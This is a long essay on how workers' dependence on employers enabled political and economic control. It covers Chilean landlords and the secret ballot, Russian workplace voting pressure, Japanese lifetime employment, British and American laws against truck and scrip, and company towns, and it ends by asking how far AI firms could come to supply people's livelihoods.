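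| Provinces | *Inquilinos* as share of farm workers, 1955 | Right-wing vote, 1957 | Right-wing vote, 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago and the northern Central Valley | 19.4% | 46.1% | 35.7% |
| Southern Central Valley and nearby regions | 11.4% | 34.2% | 27.6% |
| Far north and far south | 5.7% | 26.6% | 26.5% |

The main study in *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) compares smaller areas. The 2006 draft covers 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities and compares the elections of 1957 and 1965. The right-wing vote fell by 30.3 percentage points in municipalities with an above-median share of *inquilinos* and by 16.2 points in the rest. The difference of 14.1 points is a rough estimate of the effect of the secret ballot, because a national swing against the right should have affected both groups. In Colchagua, a province of large estates, the right's share fell from 70.2 to 22.5 percent.

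They also compared municipalities by their number of *inquilinos* per registered voter. In 1957, the right's vote share was about 6 points higher in municipalities where this ratio was 14 points higher. By 1965 the relationship had disappeared. When they considered *inquilinos* and large farms together, only the *inquilinos* helped explain the vote, which suggests that the landlords' power came from their workers' dependence and not simply from owning a lot of land.

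The evidence has some weaknesses. Baland and Robinson did not know how many *inquilinos* had registered, and the electorate grew between the two elections. They tried several assumptions about who the new voters were, and the results pointed the same way each time, but some lost statistical significance, especially when they allowed each province to follow its own trend. The Christian Democrats, a new party that appealed to rural voters, also grew quickly in these years and would have taken some votes from the right anyway. But an *inquilino* could hardly have voted for them safely while his landlord could see his ballot.

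Land prices provide separate evidence. If owning an estate brought control of votes, buyers should have paid for that control. Baland and Robinson collected 1,117 newspaper advertisements for farms from August 1956 to December 1960. After the reform, the average inflation-adjusted asking price per hectare fell by 39 percent in provinces with many *inquilinos* and by 20 percent in provinces with few. They estimate that control of votes had accounted for about a quarter of land's value. Their published abstract, which Bellemare quotes in *Land and Politics*, gives a fall of about 26 percent where ties between landlords and workers were strongest.

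These were asking prices, and sellers may have accepted less. Landowners might also have feared that a left-wing government would take their land. But a conservative won the presidency in 1958, share prices rose after his election, and Chile did not pass a law allowing large-scale expropriation until 1967.

The delay also means that *inquilinos* were still dependent when they began to vote freely. Their landlords still owned their homes and could still dismiss them. The 1958 law left both powers in place, but it hid how each worker voted, which a landlord had to know to punish him for his vote. A targeted rule can therefore stop one use of dependence without ending the dependence itself, which is much harder.

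The secret ballot may have hurt some workers. In the model, a landlord who can no longer profit from his workers' votes hires fewer of them, and those he does not hire miss out on the better pay. *Inquilinos* fell from 12.4 to 7.6 percent of Chile's farm workers between 1955 and 1965, though there could have been other reasons.

### Why secrecy protected Russian workers less

Russia's ballots were formally secret in 2011, but employers still pressured voters. Ballots in Imperial Germany were also supposed to be secret, but voters had to get them from the candidates or their agents, so a poor man often had no way to vote against the local landowner. Researchers disagree about who used their power over voters most. Frye and colleagues report that Ziblatt found more electoral fraud where a few people owned most of the land, while Mares and Zhu put more weight on industrial employers whose workers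 had little chance of finding another job.

In Russia, some employers tried to get around the secret ballot. Before the presidential election of March 2012, the Ryazan Electrical Instrument Factory made election Sunday a working day. According to Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi in *Vote Brokers, Clientelist Appeals, and Voter Turnout in Russia*, it told employees to obtain absentee ballots and vote at work. News reports said the factory threatened to dismiss those who did not vote for Vladimir Putin. Another company sent representatives to a polling station to record which of its workers came.

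An employer who cannot see how workers vote may still benefit if they think it's possible, because that belief gives them a reason to obey. After the 2012 election, 33 percent of Russian workers told interviewers that their employer could possibly find out how they had voted.

A secret ballot also does not hide whether someone voted. This may be partly why more than twice as many workers reported pressure to vote as reported pressure to vote for a particular party. In Chile, voting was compulsory for anyone who had registered, so landlords had less to gain by checking turnout. A Russian employer could help the government by getting workers to the polls, particularly if many of them already supported the ruling party or thought the employer was watching.

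An employer can threaten to punish a whole workplace for low turnout, and carry out the threat, knowing only how many of its staff voted. In October 2014, Frye and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 4,200 Russians to compare ways of persuading people to vote. Appeals from employers worked better than appeals from party activists or local officials. Threats against a whole workplace worked much better than threats against individuals, which were less effective than simply asking people to vote. People's answers to a survey may differ from what they would do at work.

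A rule against voting at work would make it harder for employers to see ballots, but someone would have to enforce it. Baland and Robinson think the Chilean reform succeeded partly because Chile had a stronger central state than its neighbours, and they warn that similar reforms may fail elsewhere. The Russian state was strong enough to enforce such a rule, but its own officials were asking for the votes. A political neutrality rule for AI firms would have the same weakness if the government enforcing it also benefited from the firms' influence.

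Publicity can limit this pressure somewhat. In a survey experiment after Russia's 2016 parliamentary election, Reuter and Szakonyi (2021) found that people were less willing to vote for an imaginary United Russia candidate when told he had used intimidation. The Ryazan factory's orders became a national scandal because supervisors had put them on company letterhead. A manager who gave the same orders aloud would have been harder to expose.

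## Did Japanese lifetime employment give workers security at the price of freedom to leave?

Employers in Russia and Chile could influence votes because they could dismiss workers who had a lot to lose. Large Japanese firms promised not to dismiss their regular staff, but those workers also had a lot to lose if they left.

### The bargain

Large Japanese firms recruit most of their regular staff straight from school or university. The OECD chapter *Implications for the Japanese employment system* cites a 2013 survey of graduates in their twenties and thirties, in which 81 percent of those in Japan had found their first job while still studying, compared with 46 percent in the United States. Recruits rarely have a trade yet, so firms choose people who seem easy to train and then move them between departments.

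Pay rises with age and years of service, and the firm pays a lump sum when a worker leaves, on top of any housing subsidy or pension. The union is usually an enterprise union, which represents the staff of a single firm.

In return for a job until retirement, workers accepted that management could move them around the company or lend them to other companies. Hamaaki, Hori and colleagues, in *Changes in the Japanese Employment System in the Two Lost Decades*, quote earlier researchers who describe this as a "long-standing agreement" between management and labour.

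Most Japanese workers never had lifetime employment. In 2016, according to the OECD chapter, about 40 percent of workers in their fifties at firms with more than 1,000 employees had never changed employer, compared with 7 percent at small firms.

### Why leaving in mid-career is expensive

Hamaaki and colleagues use a model with two periods, which can stand for the two halves of a career. Suppose a worker could earn 100 a month at any ordinary firm throughout his career. A firm offering lifetime employment pays him 80 for the first 20 years and 120 for the next 20. Ignoring interest, his average monthly pay depends on how long he stays:

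| | First 20 years | Last 20 years | Whole career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firms throughout | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lifetime employment | 80 | 120 | 100 |
| Leaves halfway | 80 | 100 | 90 |

The worker who leaves halfway gives up 20 a month for 20 years. He had already earned that money by accepting low wages when he was young. *Introducing Severance Payment Systems in Japan* (Hatta, 2018) describes seniority pay as ordinary pay combined with forced saving.

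The arrangement can still benefit both sides, because a firm that expects workers to stay can profit from training them in skills that are useful only there. Suppose a worker would produce 100 without training, and training lowers his output to 90 in the first half of his career but raises it to 130 in the second. His average output is then 110, and the firm keeps the extra 10.

But halfway through, the firm could cut his pay from 120 to 100 without giving him a reason to leave, even if moving cost him nothing.

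A firm that did this would save money at once, but graduates would stop accepting starting pay of 80. In the model, that loss matters more when the workforce and its productivity are growing quickly. When growth slows, breaking the promise can become profitable. Hatta compares the system to a Ponzi scheme, in which a firm borrows from each generation of recruits to repay the one before. The firm can offer workers a better return than a bank, as long as the number of recruits grows faster than the interest rate.

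The lump sum adds to the cost of leaving. Hatta puts it at roughly a worker's last monthly salary multiplied by his years at the firm. Someone who retires on 500,000 yen a month after 40 years would get 20 million yen. If he had changed firms after 20 years, when he was earning 400,000, and still retired on 500,000, he would have received 8 million from the first firm and 10 million from the second. He would be 2 million yen worse off, ignoring any interest on the first payment, even though the move never reduced his salary.

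### How many workers stay

The Employment Status Survey, a government survey of more than a million people, took place every five years between 1982 and 2022. Kambayashi and Kato use it to estimate how many workers stay with their employer for ten years. They compare the same age group in surveys ten years apart:

retention rate = share aged X + 10 with Y + 10 years' tenure, ten years later ÷ share aged X with Y years' tenure

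Tenure is the time a worker has spent with their current employer. Suppose that in 2012, 50 of every 100 men aged 30 to 34 had been with their employer for at least five years, and that in 2022, 40 of every 100 men aged 40 to 44 had been with theirs for at least 15 years. The retention rate is then 40 divided by 50, or 80 percent.

The actual rate for college-educated men with five years' tenure was also about 80 percent, and it hardly fell during the stagnation of the 1990s or the recessions of 2008–09 and 2020. Kambayashi and Kato (2017) report in *Long-Term Employment and Job Security over the Past 25 Years* that the US rate for such men in their early thirties fell from close to 60 percent in the 1980s to around 40 percent by the late 1990s.

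More than 70 percent of college-educated men in their early twenties who had recently joined a firm in 1982 were still there ten years later, compared with about 30 percent of those in the same position in 2012. Kambayashi and Kato argue in their 2026 study that young men now change jobs more often before settling down. Among college-educated men in their late twenties who had recently joined a firm in 2007, 58 percent stayed for ten years, compared with 56 percent of the 2002 group.

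Their figures also suggest that men are settling later. In 1997, 70 percent of college-educated men in their late thirties had been with their employer for at least five years, but by 2022 only 60 percent had. Among men in their early forties, the share was 65 percent in both years. It is too early to know whether the youngest groups will catch up as their predecessors did.

Hamaaki and colleagues concluded that the system was breaking down. They used a wage survey of employers from 1989 to 2008 and counted only men who had joined a firm straight from school or university and never left. Among university graduates aged 25 to 34 at large firms, the share of such men fell by nearly 20 percentage points between the mid-1990s and 2008. Pay also stopped rising as it once had, and by 2007–08 university graduates outside manufacturing got almost no increase after their mid-forties.

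The two groups of researchers disagree more about what counts as the survival of lifetime employment than about the facts. Both found that young men were leaving sooner while older men stayed. But a man who leaves his first firm at 25 and spends the rest of his career at a second counts as a long-term employee by Kambayashi and Kato's measure and not by the other. Kambayashi and Kato mention a warning that employers may not choose workers at random for the wage survey. That could make long-term employment look too common, so it is not an obvious explanation for the decline.

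Pay is the more important difference. Hamaaki and colleagues think many older men stayed in jobs with disappointing wages because they could not find other work without taking a large pay cut. Employers could therefore hold down their pay without losing them. A retention rate of 80 percent would not show whether workers stayed because they were content or because they were stuck.

### What movers earn

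In a 2016 survey cited by the OECD, 60 percent of Japanese employees said they would prefer to work for one company throughout their career. But other evidence suggests that some stay with their employer because they have no better job to go to.

Nakamura (2023), in *What is "Labor Mobility" That Makes People Happy?*, reports a 2020 survey of urban university graduates in their thirties and forties in five countries. In the United States, France, Denmark and China, more than 70 percent of those who had changed jobs raised their income by at least 5 percent. In Japan, 45 percent did, while 18 percent saw their income fall by at least 5 percent. Only about one in ten Japanese job changers got a higher position, compared with more than four in ten elsewhere. The Japanese graduates were less satisfied with their work and pay than those in the other countries, but about as likely to want to quit.

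Nakamura partly blames rigid pay scales. A Japanese firm hiring an experienced manager often fits him into its own scale, even if he earned more in his last job.

*The Future of the Japanese Long-Term Employment Society* (Ikeda, Tagami and Sakai, 2022) drew on a 2019 national survey in which regular employees who had changed jobs earned less than those who had stayed, even in service industries where moving was common. Outside finance and real estate, fewer than a quarter of job changers aged 35 to 59 had joined their present employer after turning 40. Movers lost less pay when the new job involved similar tasks.

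These comparisons do not show exactly what a typical worker would lose by moving. Some movers may have earned less because they had lost their previous jobs or were already doing badly. But the people with the most to lose probably did not move.

More recent figures show gains for many movers but large losses for others. Persol Career's *doda Report on Salary Changes Before and After Changing Jobs* (2026) covers people who found new jobs through its recruitment service in February 2026. Pay rose for 59.5 percent of them, by an average of 728,000 yen a year. The average gain across the whole group was only 74,000 yen, so the rest must have lost nearly 890,000 yen each on average. The service's clients may not be typical of Japanese movers. The results are also weak evidence that moving has become more rewarding since 2020, because Nakamura counted only raises of at least 5 percent.

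### What firms gained in return

Firms that promised long careers gained wide control over where and how people worked. In the Toa Paint case of 1986, Japan's Supreme Court held that a firm could transfer an employee to another city without his consent if its work rules allowed transfers and his contract did not limit him to one place. A transfer was invalid if it had no business purpose, had an improper motive, or caused hardship well beyond what workers normally had to accept. Separation from one's family did not usually count as such hardship.

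Posting employees away from their families is common enough in Japan to have a name, *tanshin funin*. The Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training's *Japan's Employment System and Public Policy* describes two newer schemes that give staff more influence. Employees tell the company about their family circumstances and wishes under one, and apply for vacancies within the firm under the other. But departments that do not want to release someone can still obstruct a transfer.

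Regular staff also worked long hours. Their job descriptions were vague, so it was unclear when their work was finished, and the OECD chapter reports that they generally felt unable to refuse overtime. A 2018 reform introduced Japan's first overtime limits backed by penalties, normally 45 hours a month and 360 a year.

Slow promotion gave people another reason to keep working hard. In a survey published in 1998, Japanese firms waited almost eight years on average before promoting some graduates ahead of others who had joined at the same time. American firms waited a little over three. Half of an entering group had run out of promotion prospects after about 22 years in Japan and nine in the United States. A Japanese employee in his late thirties could therefore still hope for a promotion, and he would lose that chance by leaving or offending his managers.

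Deferred pay made some older workers expensive. If the worker in the example produced only 110 in the second half of his career instead of 130, the firm would lose 10 a month by paying him 120. From the late 1970s, large firms increasingly moved middle-aged and older staff to subsidiaries and business partners. During the recession of the 1990s, many offered extra retirement money to people in their late forties and fifties who agreed to leave.

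Not everyone who resigned did so willingly. In fiscal 2016, government advice services received about 22,000 enquiries about pressure to resign, 37,000 about dismissal and 71,000 about bullying and harassment. The Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training suggests that some of the harassment cases may have involved attempts to push people out. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that an employer may owe damages if it asks someone to resign so persistently that they have little choice. Workers can also cancel a resignation their employer obtained through threats.

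### The rule against dismissal

Employers pressured workers to resign partly because dismissing them was difficult. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that a dismissal is invalid if it lacks objectively reasonable grounds and is not appropriate "in general societal terms". Two years later it rejected the dismissal of a radio announcer who had twice overslept and missed all or part of a news bulletin. Parliament wrote the rule into law in 2003.

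For layoffs, courts consider four things:

- whether the firm needed to reduce its staff
- whether it first tried alternatives, such as transfers, less overtime, a hiring freeze or cuts in non-regular staff
- whether it chose whom to dismiss by fair standards
- whether it explained its plans and consulted the workers or their union.

If a dismissal is invalid, the contract continues and the firm owes the employee the lost wages. Returning to work is harder, because the employee has no established right to be given work.

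Hatta, who favours reform, argues that these rules close the market to experienced workers. If a firm can't dismiss an engineer who seemed promising at 22 but whose skills are now outdated, it may have no vacancy for someone with newer skills. Hiring anyone is also riskier when the firm may have to keep them until retirement. Hatta thinks large firms therefore prefer graduates of leading universities, whom they expect to adapt as the firm's needs change, over people with skills they could use immediately.

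People who graduate during a recession can miss their main chance of a regular job. Japan calls those who left education between 1993 and 2005 the "employment ice age generation". The OECD chapter reports that the share of men with full-time jobs in their thirties was about 10 percent lower in this generation than in older ones.

Hatta would keep the protections in existing contracts but let firms and new recruits agree in advance on a payment for dismissal. This is fairer than removing protection from everyone, because older workers have already accepted years of low pay in return for security.

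The concern about hiring is reasonable, because a provider that cannot drop people has reason to be careful about whom it takes on. Rules against cutting people off from AI services could create the same problem. But the law probably isn't the whole explanation. Lifetime employment was already spreading in the 1950s, two decades before the Supreme Court's ruling, and the rigid pay scales Nakamura describes would discourage experienced applicants even if dismissal were easier.

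### Who was left out

Firms could protect regular staff partly because they used non-regular workers, such as temporary and part-time staff, as a buffer when business was poor. The second of the courts' tests encourages firms to let these workers go first. Since a 2012 reform, workers whose fixed-term contracts add up to more than five years with one employer can demand a permanent contract. Some major companies responded by planning to end contracts before workers qualified.

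Employers did not traditionally expect women to stay, even in regular jobs. In 1982, 26 percent of college-educated female workers in their early thirties had been with their employer for at least five years, compared with 63 percent of men. By 2022, the figures were 45 percent for women and 52 percent for men. Frequent transfers and long hours still make it hard to hold regular jobs while raising children. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Average Wage Rises 3.1 Pct in 2025*, women working full time earned 76.6 percent as much as men that year, the narrowest gap since comparable records began in 1976.

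Workers at small firms had the same legal protection against unfair dismissal but often could not afford to use it. Hatta points out that a lawsuit is expensive relative to their pay, while employees of large firms usually have a company union to support them. Small firms therefore have less reason to fear being sued.

### Why abuse was milder than in the coal towns

A Japanese employee in his forties could lose more by leaving his company than many coal miners, who moved often. Yet large Japanese firms generally did not treat their regular staff the way coal companies treated union supporters, partly because the firms could not easily threaten staff with dismissal. Workers could also quit with two weeks' notice, and a company rule that resignations needed its approval had no legal force.

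Coal companies often dismissed miners for joining a union, while Japanese law prohibited this. After the Second World War, Japanese unions fought hard against dismissals. But an enterprise union's members all depend on the same firm, which gives the union a reason to accept transfers and overtime if they help save jobs. This may be why regular workers had strong job security but much less control over their time.

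Japanese firms also had to protect their reputations. Coal companies needed to attract workers too, but many of those workers expected to stay only a few months. A Japanese firm asked recruits to accept low pay for years in return for a promise about their forties and fifties, so a reputation for breaking promises would have been far more damaging. It also needed the people it had trained. In the original example, the firm lost 10 a month when a worker left halfway through his career. Hatta reports that many firms kept their promises during recessions to keep attracting good recruits, though some in serious financial trouble did not.

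State welfare made leaving a job less risky. Japan has had universal health insurance since 1961, so workers who lost their jobs kept their access to a doctor, whereas in a coal town they could lose it. Japan also has public pensions and unemployment insurance. However, Ikeda and colleagues describe long-term employment as part of the safety net, and the government has relied on it. As the pension age rose, the state required firms to keep employing people who wanted to work until 65. Those who continued past 60 normally earned 50 to 70 percent of their former pay.

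Reputation and the need for trained workers probably explain most of the system's early generosity, since large firms offered long careers before the courts required them to. None of this helped people outside the firm, such as the fishing families of Minamata. The law became more important for regular staff after growth slowed and firms had more to gain by breaking their promises. Firms still kept most of their established workers, but hired fewer graduates, pressed some older employees to leave, and held down late-career pay. Workers could defend their jobs in court, but had little chance of enforcing an unwritten promise of rising pay.

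## Which laws limited employers' power over dependent workers, and did they work?

A Japanese employee who lost his job unfairly could take his employer to court. Britain's Truck Acts, which banned paying wages in goods, also relied on workers to bring cases, but for much of the nineteenth century few miners could afford to. ("Truck" is an old word for barter.)

### Britain's Truck Acts

The Truck Act of 1831 required employers in mining, ironmaking and other listed trades to pay wages in full "in the current coin of the realm". The MP Anthony Mundella told Parliament how Scottish mine owners soon got around it (Hansard, *HC Deb 12 July 1870 vol 203 cc137-53*). A miner who wanted some of his pay early received coins at the company office, took them to the company store, and exchanged them for a "line", an order for goods of the same value. The coins went back to the office for the next man.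 Mundella reckoned that an employer could make £400 or £500 of advances with £50 in coin. If a miner kept his coins, a clerk put a cross in his book and refused him the next advance.

Miners needed advances because many works paid only once a fortnight or month. Some employers advanced money that workers could spend anywhere, but charged "poundage", often a shilling in the pound. On an advance taken a week before payday, that was 5 percent interest for one week, or 260 percent a year.

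A commission of inquiry followed the debate. *General Description of the Truck System*, which contains its findings on Scotland, describes the case of William Dodds, whose workmates raised 24 shillings for him when his son died in 1870. The office advanced the money against their wages but gave Dodds half of it as store credit. When a second son died two weeks later, the clerk did the same, though Dodds owed the store nothing and needed cash for the burial. At another works, the storekeeper and the foreman together chose which men to dismiss when trade was slack.

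Prosecutions were rare. The public prosecutor at Hamilton told the commission that enforcing the Act was not his job, and that a miner would have to hire a lawyer and bring the case himself. Mundella mentioned workers who had spent £15 to get an employer fined £5. Magistrates could give an informer part of the fine, according to an 1871 newspaper report in Old Mersey Times' *Prescot Watchmakers and the "Truck System" 1871*. Even the whole £5 would have left these workers £10 out of pocket. An informer could also expect his employer to punish him. Chile's secret ballot did not depend on workers complaining, because it hid every worker's vote.

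The same Act applied throughout Britain, but its results varied widely by region. Mundella said that truck had disappeared from Lancashire by 1870. In Scotland, it had been fading in the east since about 1831 but was still common in the west. Employers in the east paid weekly or fortnightly and generally did not charge for advances, so their workers had less need of the store. The Act may have helped in some places, but it clearly was not enough to end truck.

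The Spectator's *Have No Truck* (1960) calls the 1831 Act "a dismal failure" and says truck ended mainly because workers and their unions disliked it. The article was arguing for repeal, and it leaves out an important change in 1887, when Parliament gave factory and mine inspectors the job of enforcing the law. Parliament also banned poundage, the practice of charging interest on wage advances, as the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG) notes.

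A strict ban on payment in kind could also prohibit harmless arrangements. In 1940 a warehouse packer recovered £397 10s, the value of 15 years of dinners and teas, because his employer had provided the meals directly. To comply, the employer should have paid him ten shillings a week more and deducted it with his written consent. Parliament repealed the 1831 Act in the Wages Act 1986.

### American scrip laws

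In 1881, Pennsylvania banned employers from paying wages in store orders. A state survey had found company store prices about 17 percent higher than prices elsewhere, according to *Contested Meanings of Freedom* (2013), Laura Phillips Sawyer's history of the law. In 1922, the Coal Commission found a gap of only 4 to 7 percent in other states, so companies may well have overcharged more in the early years.

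An ironworker named Wigeman tested Pennsylvania's ban on paying workers in store orders. His employer had cut his rate from $4 to $3.60 a ton, counted 2,240 pounds as a ton, and went on paying him largely in store orders. A legal ton was 2,000 pounds, so he was earning about $3.21 per legal ton. He sued for $87.67. In *Godcharles & Co. v. Wigeman* (1886), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania agreed with him about the ton but struck down the ban. It called the ban "an insulting attempt to put the laborer under a legislative tutelage" and said that a worker could sell his labour for goods if he wished, although Wigeman was suing because he wanted money.

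The U.S. Supreme Court took a different view in *Knoxville Iron v. Harbison* (1901). A Tennessee law required companies to redeem store orders in cash. Samuel Harbison had bought up coal orders that an iron company had issued as wages, and he demanded cash for them. With two justices dissenting, the Court upheld the law and a judgment of $1,702.66 in his favour. States could now pass such laws without violating the federal constitution, though their own courts could still strike them down. In *Union Sawmill Company v. Felsenthal* (1908), the Arkansas Supreme Court rejected a scrip law because it exempted some coal mines without good reason.

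Harbison bought store orders, and buyers like him could enforce the law more easily than workers could. If a miner sells a dollar of scrip to a shopkeeper for 75 cents and the company must redeem it for a dollar, the shopkeeper gains 25 cents and has a reason to sue if the company refuses. Competition among shopkeepers for that profit should push the price they pay miners towards a dollar. In *Atkins v. Grey Eagle Coal Co.* (1915), a trader in Mingo County, West Virginia, had won a $72 judgment on scrip he had bought, and the company appealed to the state's Supreme Court of Appeals.

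According to e-WV, West Virginia's 1891 scrip law had tiny penalties, and officials did not enforce it. In the 1920s coal company lobbyists wrote a new law that made scrip non-transferable. Shopkeepers then had much less reason to accept scrip, and the miners lost them as their most useful allies in court.

By 1936, about two-thirds of the states had laws on how employers could pay wages, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey (1936). Sixteen states made it illegal to force workers to use a particular store, and five regulated company-store prices. Pennsylvania barred mining and manufacturing corporations from running company stores, but a separate firm with the same owners could run one. The Frick coke company's stores, for instance, belonged to the Union Supply Company.

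Most of these laws also did not regulate credit. *Cambria Coal Co. v. Cooper*, a Tennessee case from 1932, describes a mine that paid its five or six hundred men fully in cash twice a month and issued scrip only as credit between paydays.

The federal Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a minimum wage, at first 25 cents an hour, and let employers count housing and meals towards it only at cost. Under federal rules scrip did not count as payment of wages, but companies could still use it for advances within a pay period. Soft-coal miners already earned around three times the minimum, so the Act made little difference to most of them. Many companies went on issuing scrip until the late 1950s, according to Appalachian History's *Company Store Scrip* (2018), which attributes scrip's end to both legal and economic change.

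### Making Pullman sell its town

After the Pullman strike, the Illinois attorney general sued to revoke the company's charter, which allowed it to make railway cars and to own whatever land its business needed. The company argued that this included the town, because only about 25 houses had stood within two miles of the site and skilled men would not have come without homes.

In *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co* (1898), the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled against the company's ownership of the town, with three judges dissenting. The majority noted that Chicago was a few miles away by rail and thought private builders and shopkeepers would have supplied everything the workers needed. It added that a town whose streets, schools, shops and churches all belonged to one company was against public policy. The court let the company keep its office building in Chicago and continue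 selling whisky on its trains.

This reasoning did little to help coal miners. The judges accepted that a remote mine or sawmill might have to house its workers, so the ruling protected workers least where they had the fewest alternatives. The argument also depended on a narrow charter, so it became much weaker as states came to let companies incorporate for almost any lawful purpose.

Even at Pullman the change was slow. The court set a deadline of 1904, but the company got a five-year extension and did not begin selling the homes until 1907. Residents could buy first, at low prices and with small down payments and long mortgages, according to the Newberry Library's *Financial Records*. The company's ledgers list mortgage loans until 1919, so some residents apparently still owed money to their old landlord. But a buyer who lost his job could keep his home if he kept up the payments.

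Selling the homes did not give workers more say at the factory. In 1904, before most of the homes changed hands, the company locked out union members and defeated them easily, according to the National Park Service's *The Pullman Story Part 2*. It later switched from wooden cars to steel ones and hired less skilled workers at lower wages. Three or four families often shared a house, according to the Newberry Library's *John McLean* (2021). The neighbourhood still depended on the factory for jobs and suffered when it closed in 1981.

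### Free speech on company property

Pullman lost its town because of limits on what it could own. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what a company could forbid in a town it was allowed to own. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature on a pavement in Chickasaw, Alabama, a town owned by a shipbuilding company. When she refused to leave, a deputy sheriff paid by the company arrested her for trespass.

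Justice Hugo Black reasoned that a city that owned the pavement could not have banned her literature, and he asked whether private ownership made a difference. He compared the town to a privately owned bridge or ferry, whose owner cannot run it as freely as a farmer runs a farm. The more an owner opens property to the public for his own benefit, he wrote, the more the public's rights limit his. He added that the residents of Chickasaw, as citizens, needed uncensored information to make political decisions. The Court gave their freedom of speech and religion more weight than the company's property rights and overturned the conviction by five votes to three.

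The majority's rule applied only to a place that worked like a town, so it was narrower than Justice Stanley Reed suggested in dissent. He objected that people could now stay on private land against the owner's wishes merely because they wanted to spread their religious views there. The Court also accepted that the company could close the whole town to the public. And because Marsh neither worked for the company nor rented from it, the case did not protect residents from losing a job or a house for what they said.

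In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court extended the principle to pickets at a shopping centre, reasoning that the centre served as the community's business district. It reversed course in *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976), a case about warehouse workers who were on strike against a shoe company and picketed one of its shops in a mall near Atlanta. The Court held that a mall was not a town, that the Constitution gave the strikers no right to picket there, and that any such right would have to come from labour law.

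Courts have also refused to treat online platforms as company towns. In 1996 a federal court rejected the comparison when a bulk emailer made it against AOL, which had blocked its messages. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected it when PragerU, a conservative media organisation, challenged YouTube's restrictions on its videos. The appeals court read *Marsh* as covering only private owners that do everything a town government does, and held that hosting other people's speech is not enough. On this reasoning, *Marsh* probably would not cover an AI provider either, however many people relied on it, unless it also ran the place where they lived.

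### The right to join a union

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 addressed the ban on union members, which miners could not escape by changing mines. It made it illegal to dismiss workers for joining a union and required employers to bargain with a union that most of their workers had chosen. It also created a federal board to hold elections and prosecute violations, so a dismissed miner, unlike a Scottish miner in 1870, did not have to pay for a case himself.

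However, the Act came too late to explain the union's return to most coal towns. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 had already promised workers the right to organise. By that autumn, the United Mine Workers had recruited most miners in the Appalachian coalfields and signed a contract with their employers.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gave workers a lasting right to organise. The Supreme Court struck down the 1933 law in 1935. The following May it struck down a separate coal industry law, which would have stopped companies from making miners live in company houses or shop at company stores. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the justices held that mining was a local business whose labour conditions Congress could not regulate. But in 1937 the Court upheld the 1935 Act, in a case about a steelmaker that had dismissed union men in the company town of Aliquippa,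 Pennsylvania.

The Act probably mattered most where employers were still resisting unions. In Harlan County, Kentucky, operators had kept the union away with armed deputies. They signed a contract in 1938, after Senate hearings exposed their methods and federal prosecutors put many of them on trial for conspiring to violate the Act. The jury could not agree on a verdict, so the prosecution itself, rather than a conviction, seems to have pushed them to sign.

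The Act also weakened companies' control over who could enter their towns. In 1949 the Supreme Court agreed with the labour board that textile mills in North Carolina had acted illegally when they refused a union the only meeting hall in town. Outside organisers still have no general right to enter an employer's land, but courts make an exception where organisers cannot otherwise reach the workers, as in an isolated mining camp. This exception is most useful in remote places, where the Pullman ruling was least useful.

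### Laws or cars?

Boyd attributes the decline of company towns mainly to cars and highways. In the earlier example, a company could make a miner 20 a month worse off before he left, and 15 of that came from the cost of moving. If he owns a car and rents from a private landlord within driving distance of both mines, he can change jobs without moving house. That 15 might then fall to 2, so the company could make him only 7 a month worse off before he left. A car also brings more mines and shops within reach.

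Competition fits the evidence on store prices and scrip better than the law does. Companies had mostly stopped forcing miners to use their stores by the 1920s, when West Virginia's scrip law still had no practical effect and the federal wage law was more than a decade away. e-WV attributes the decline of scrip to cars, mail-order shopping and easier credit. Fishback found that competition had kept American store prices down, and it had also put some pressure on Scottish employers. The manager of the Drumpellier collieries told the truck commission that he had trouble hiring good men because of the store.

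It is harder to say what ended company housing. In 1922–23 about half of American soft-coal miners still lived in company houses. Over the next three decades cars spread, the union won higher wages, and machines replaced many miners, and the effects of these changes are difficult to separate. Some towns ended because the mine shut, so their residents stopped depending on the company only because they had lost their jobs there.

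A change in the law, not access to cars, explains the union's return in 1933. Organisers told miners that the president wanted them to join, and most miners in Appalachia did so within a few months. This was near the bottom of the Depression, when few other mines were hiring and a car was of little use for finding work. Being able to travel had not been enough at Pullman either, where workers had trains to Chicago from the start but many still rented from the company because they feared for their jobs. The 1933 law had weak penalties, but miners made up for that by striking at mines that refused to recognise the union.

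## How close are AI firms to supplying people's livelihoods?

No AI firm today supplies most of the livelihood of any large group of people other than its own staff. More than a billion people use AI, but they pay their rent from wages, pensions, savings or public benefits. Few would lose their home or their doctor if a chatbot company closed their account.

People could come to depend on an AI firm for their livelihoods if it paid them directly, funded a state that pays them, supplied the services they live on, or ran the systems through which a state delivers services. The type of dependence affects whom the firm could threaten. A firm that pays or serves people directly could cut off one person, as a coal company could. A firm that only pays taxes could not do that, but it might have great influence over the government that spends them.

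### Paying people directly

To support the public, a firm would need enormous profits, and either owners willing to give them away or a law requiring it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made a narrower suggestion in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wrote that companies might be able to pay their employees "even long after they are no longer providing economic value", and that Anthropic was considering how to do this for its own staff. Someone who had never worked for such a company would get nothing under this arrangement, much as temporary workers in Japan got little from lifetime employment.

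Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, was an early supporter of basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He helped fund a study in which the nonprofit OpenResearch paid 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates that paying every American adult the same amount would cost about $3.1 trillion a year. Amodei imagines that AI companies, chip makers and firms that build on AI might one day take in a combined $3 trillion or so a year, which would not quite cover the payments even if the firms had no costs of their own.

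Altman's later proposals would give people a share of what AI firms own or produce. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed that large companies give 2.5 percent of their market value in shares each year to a fund for all adult citizens. In a 2024 podcast interview, he suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would receive a share of a future model's computing power to use, sell or give away.

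A share of computing power would be payment in kind. If people could sell it freely, it would be nearly as good as money. But if the provider restricted sales, people could use it only with that provider, like non-transferable scrip.

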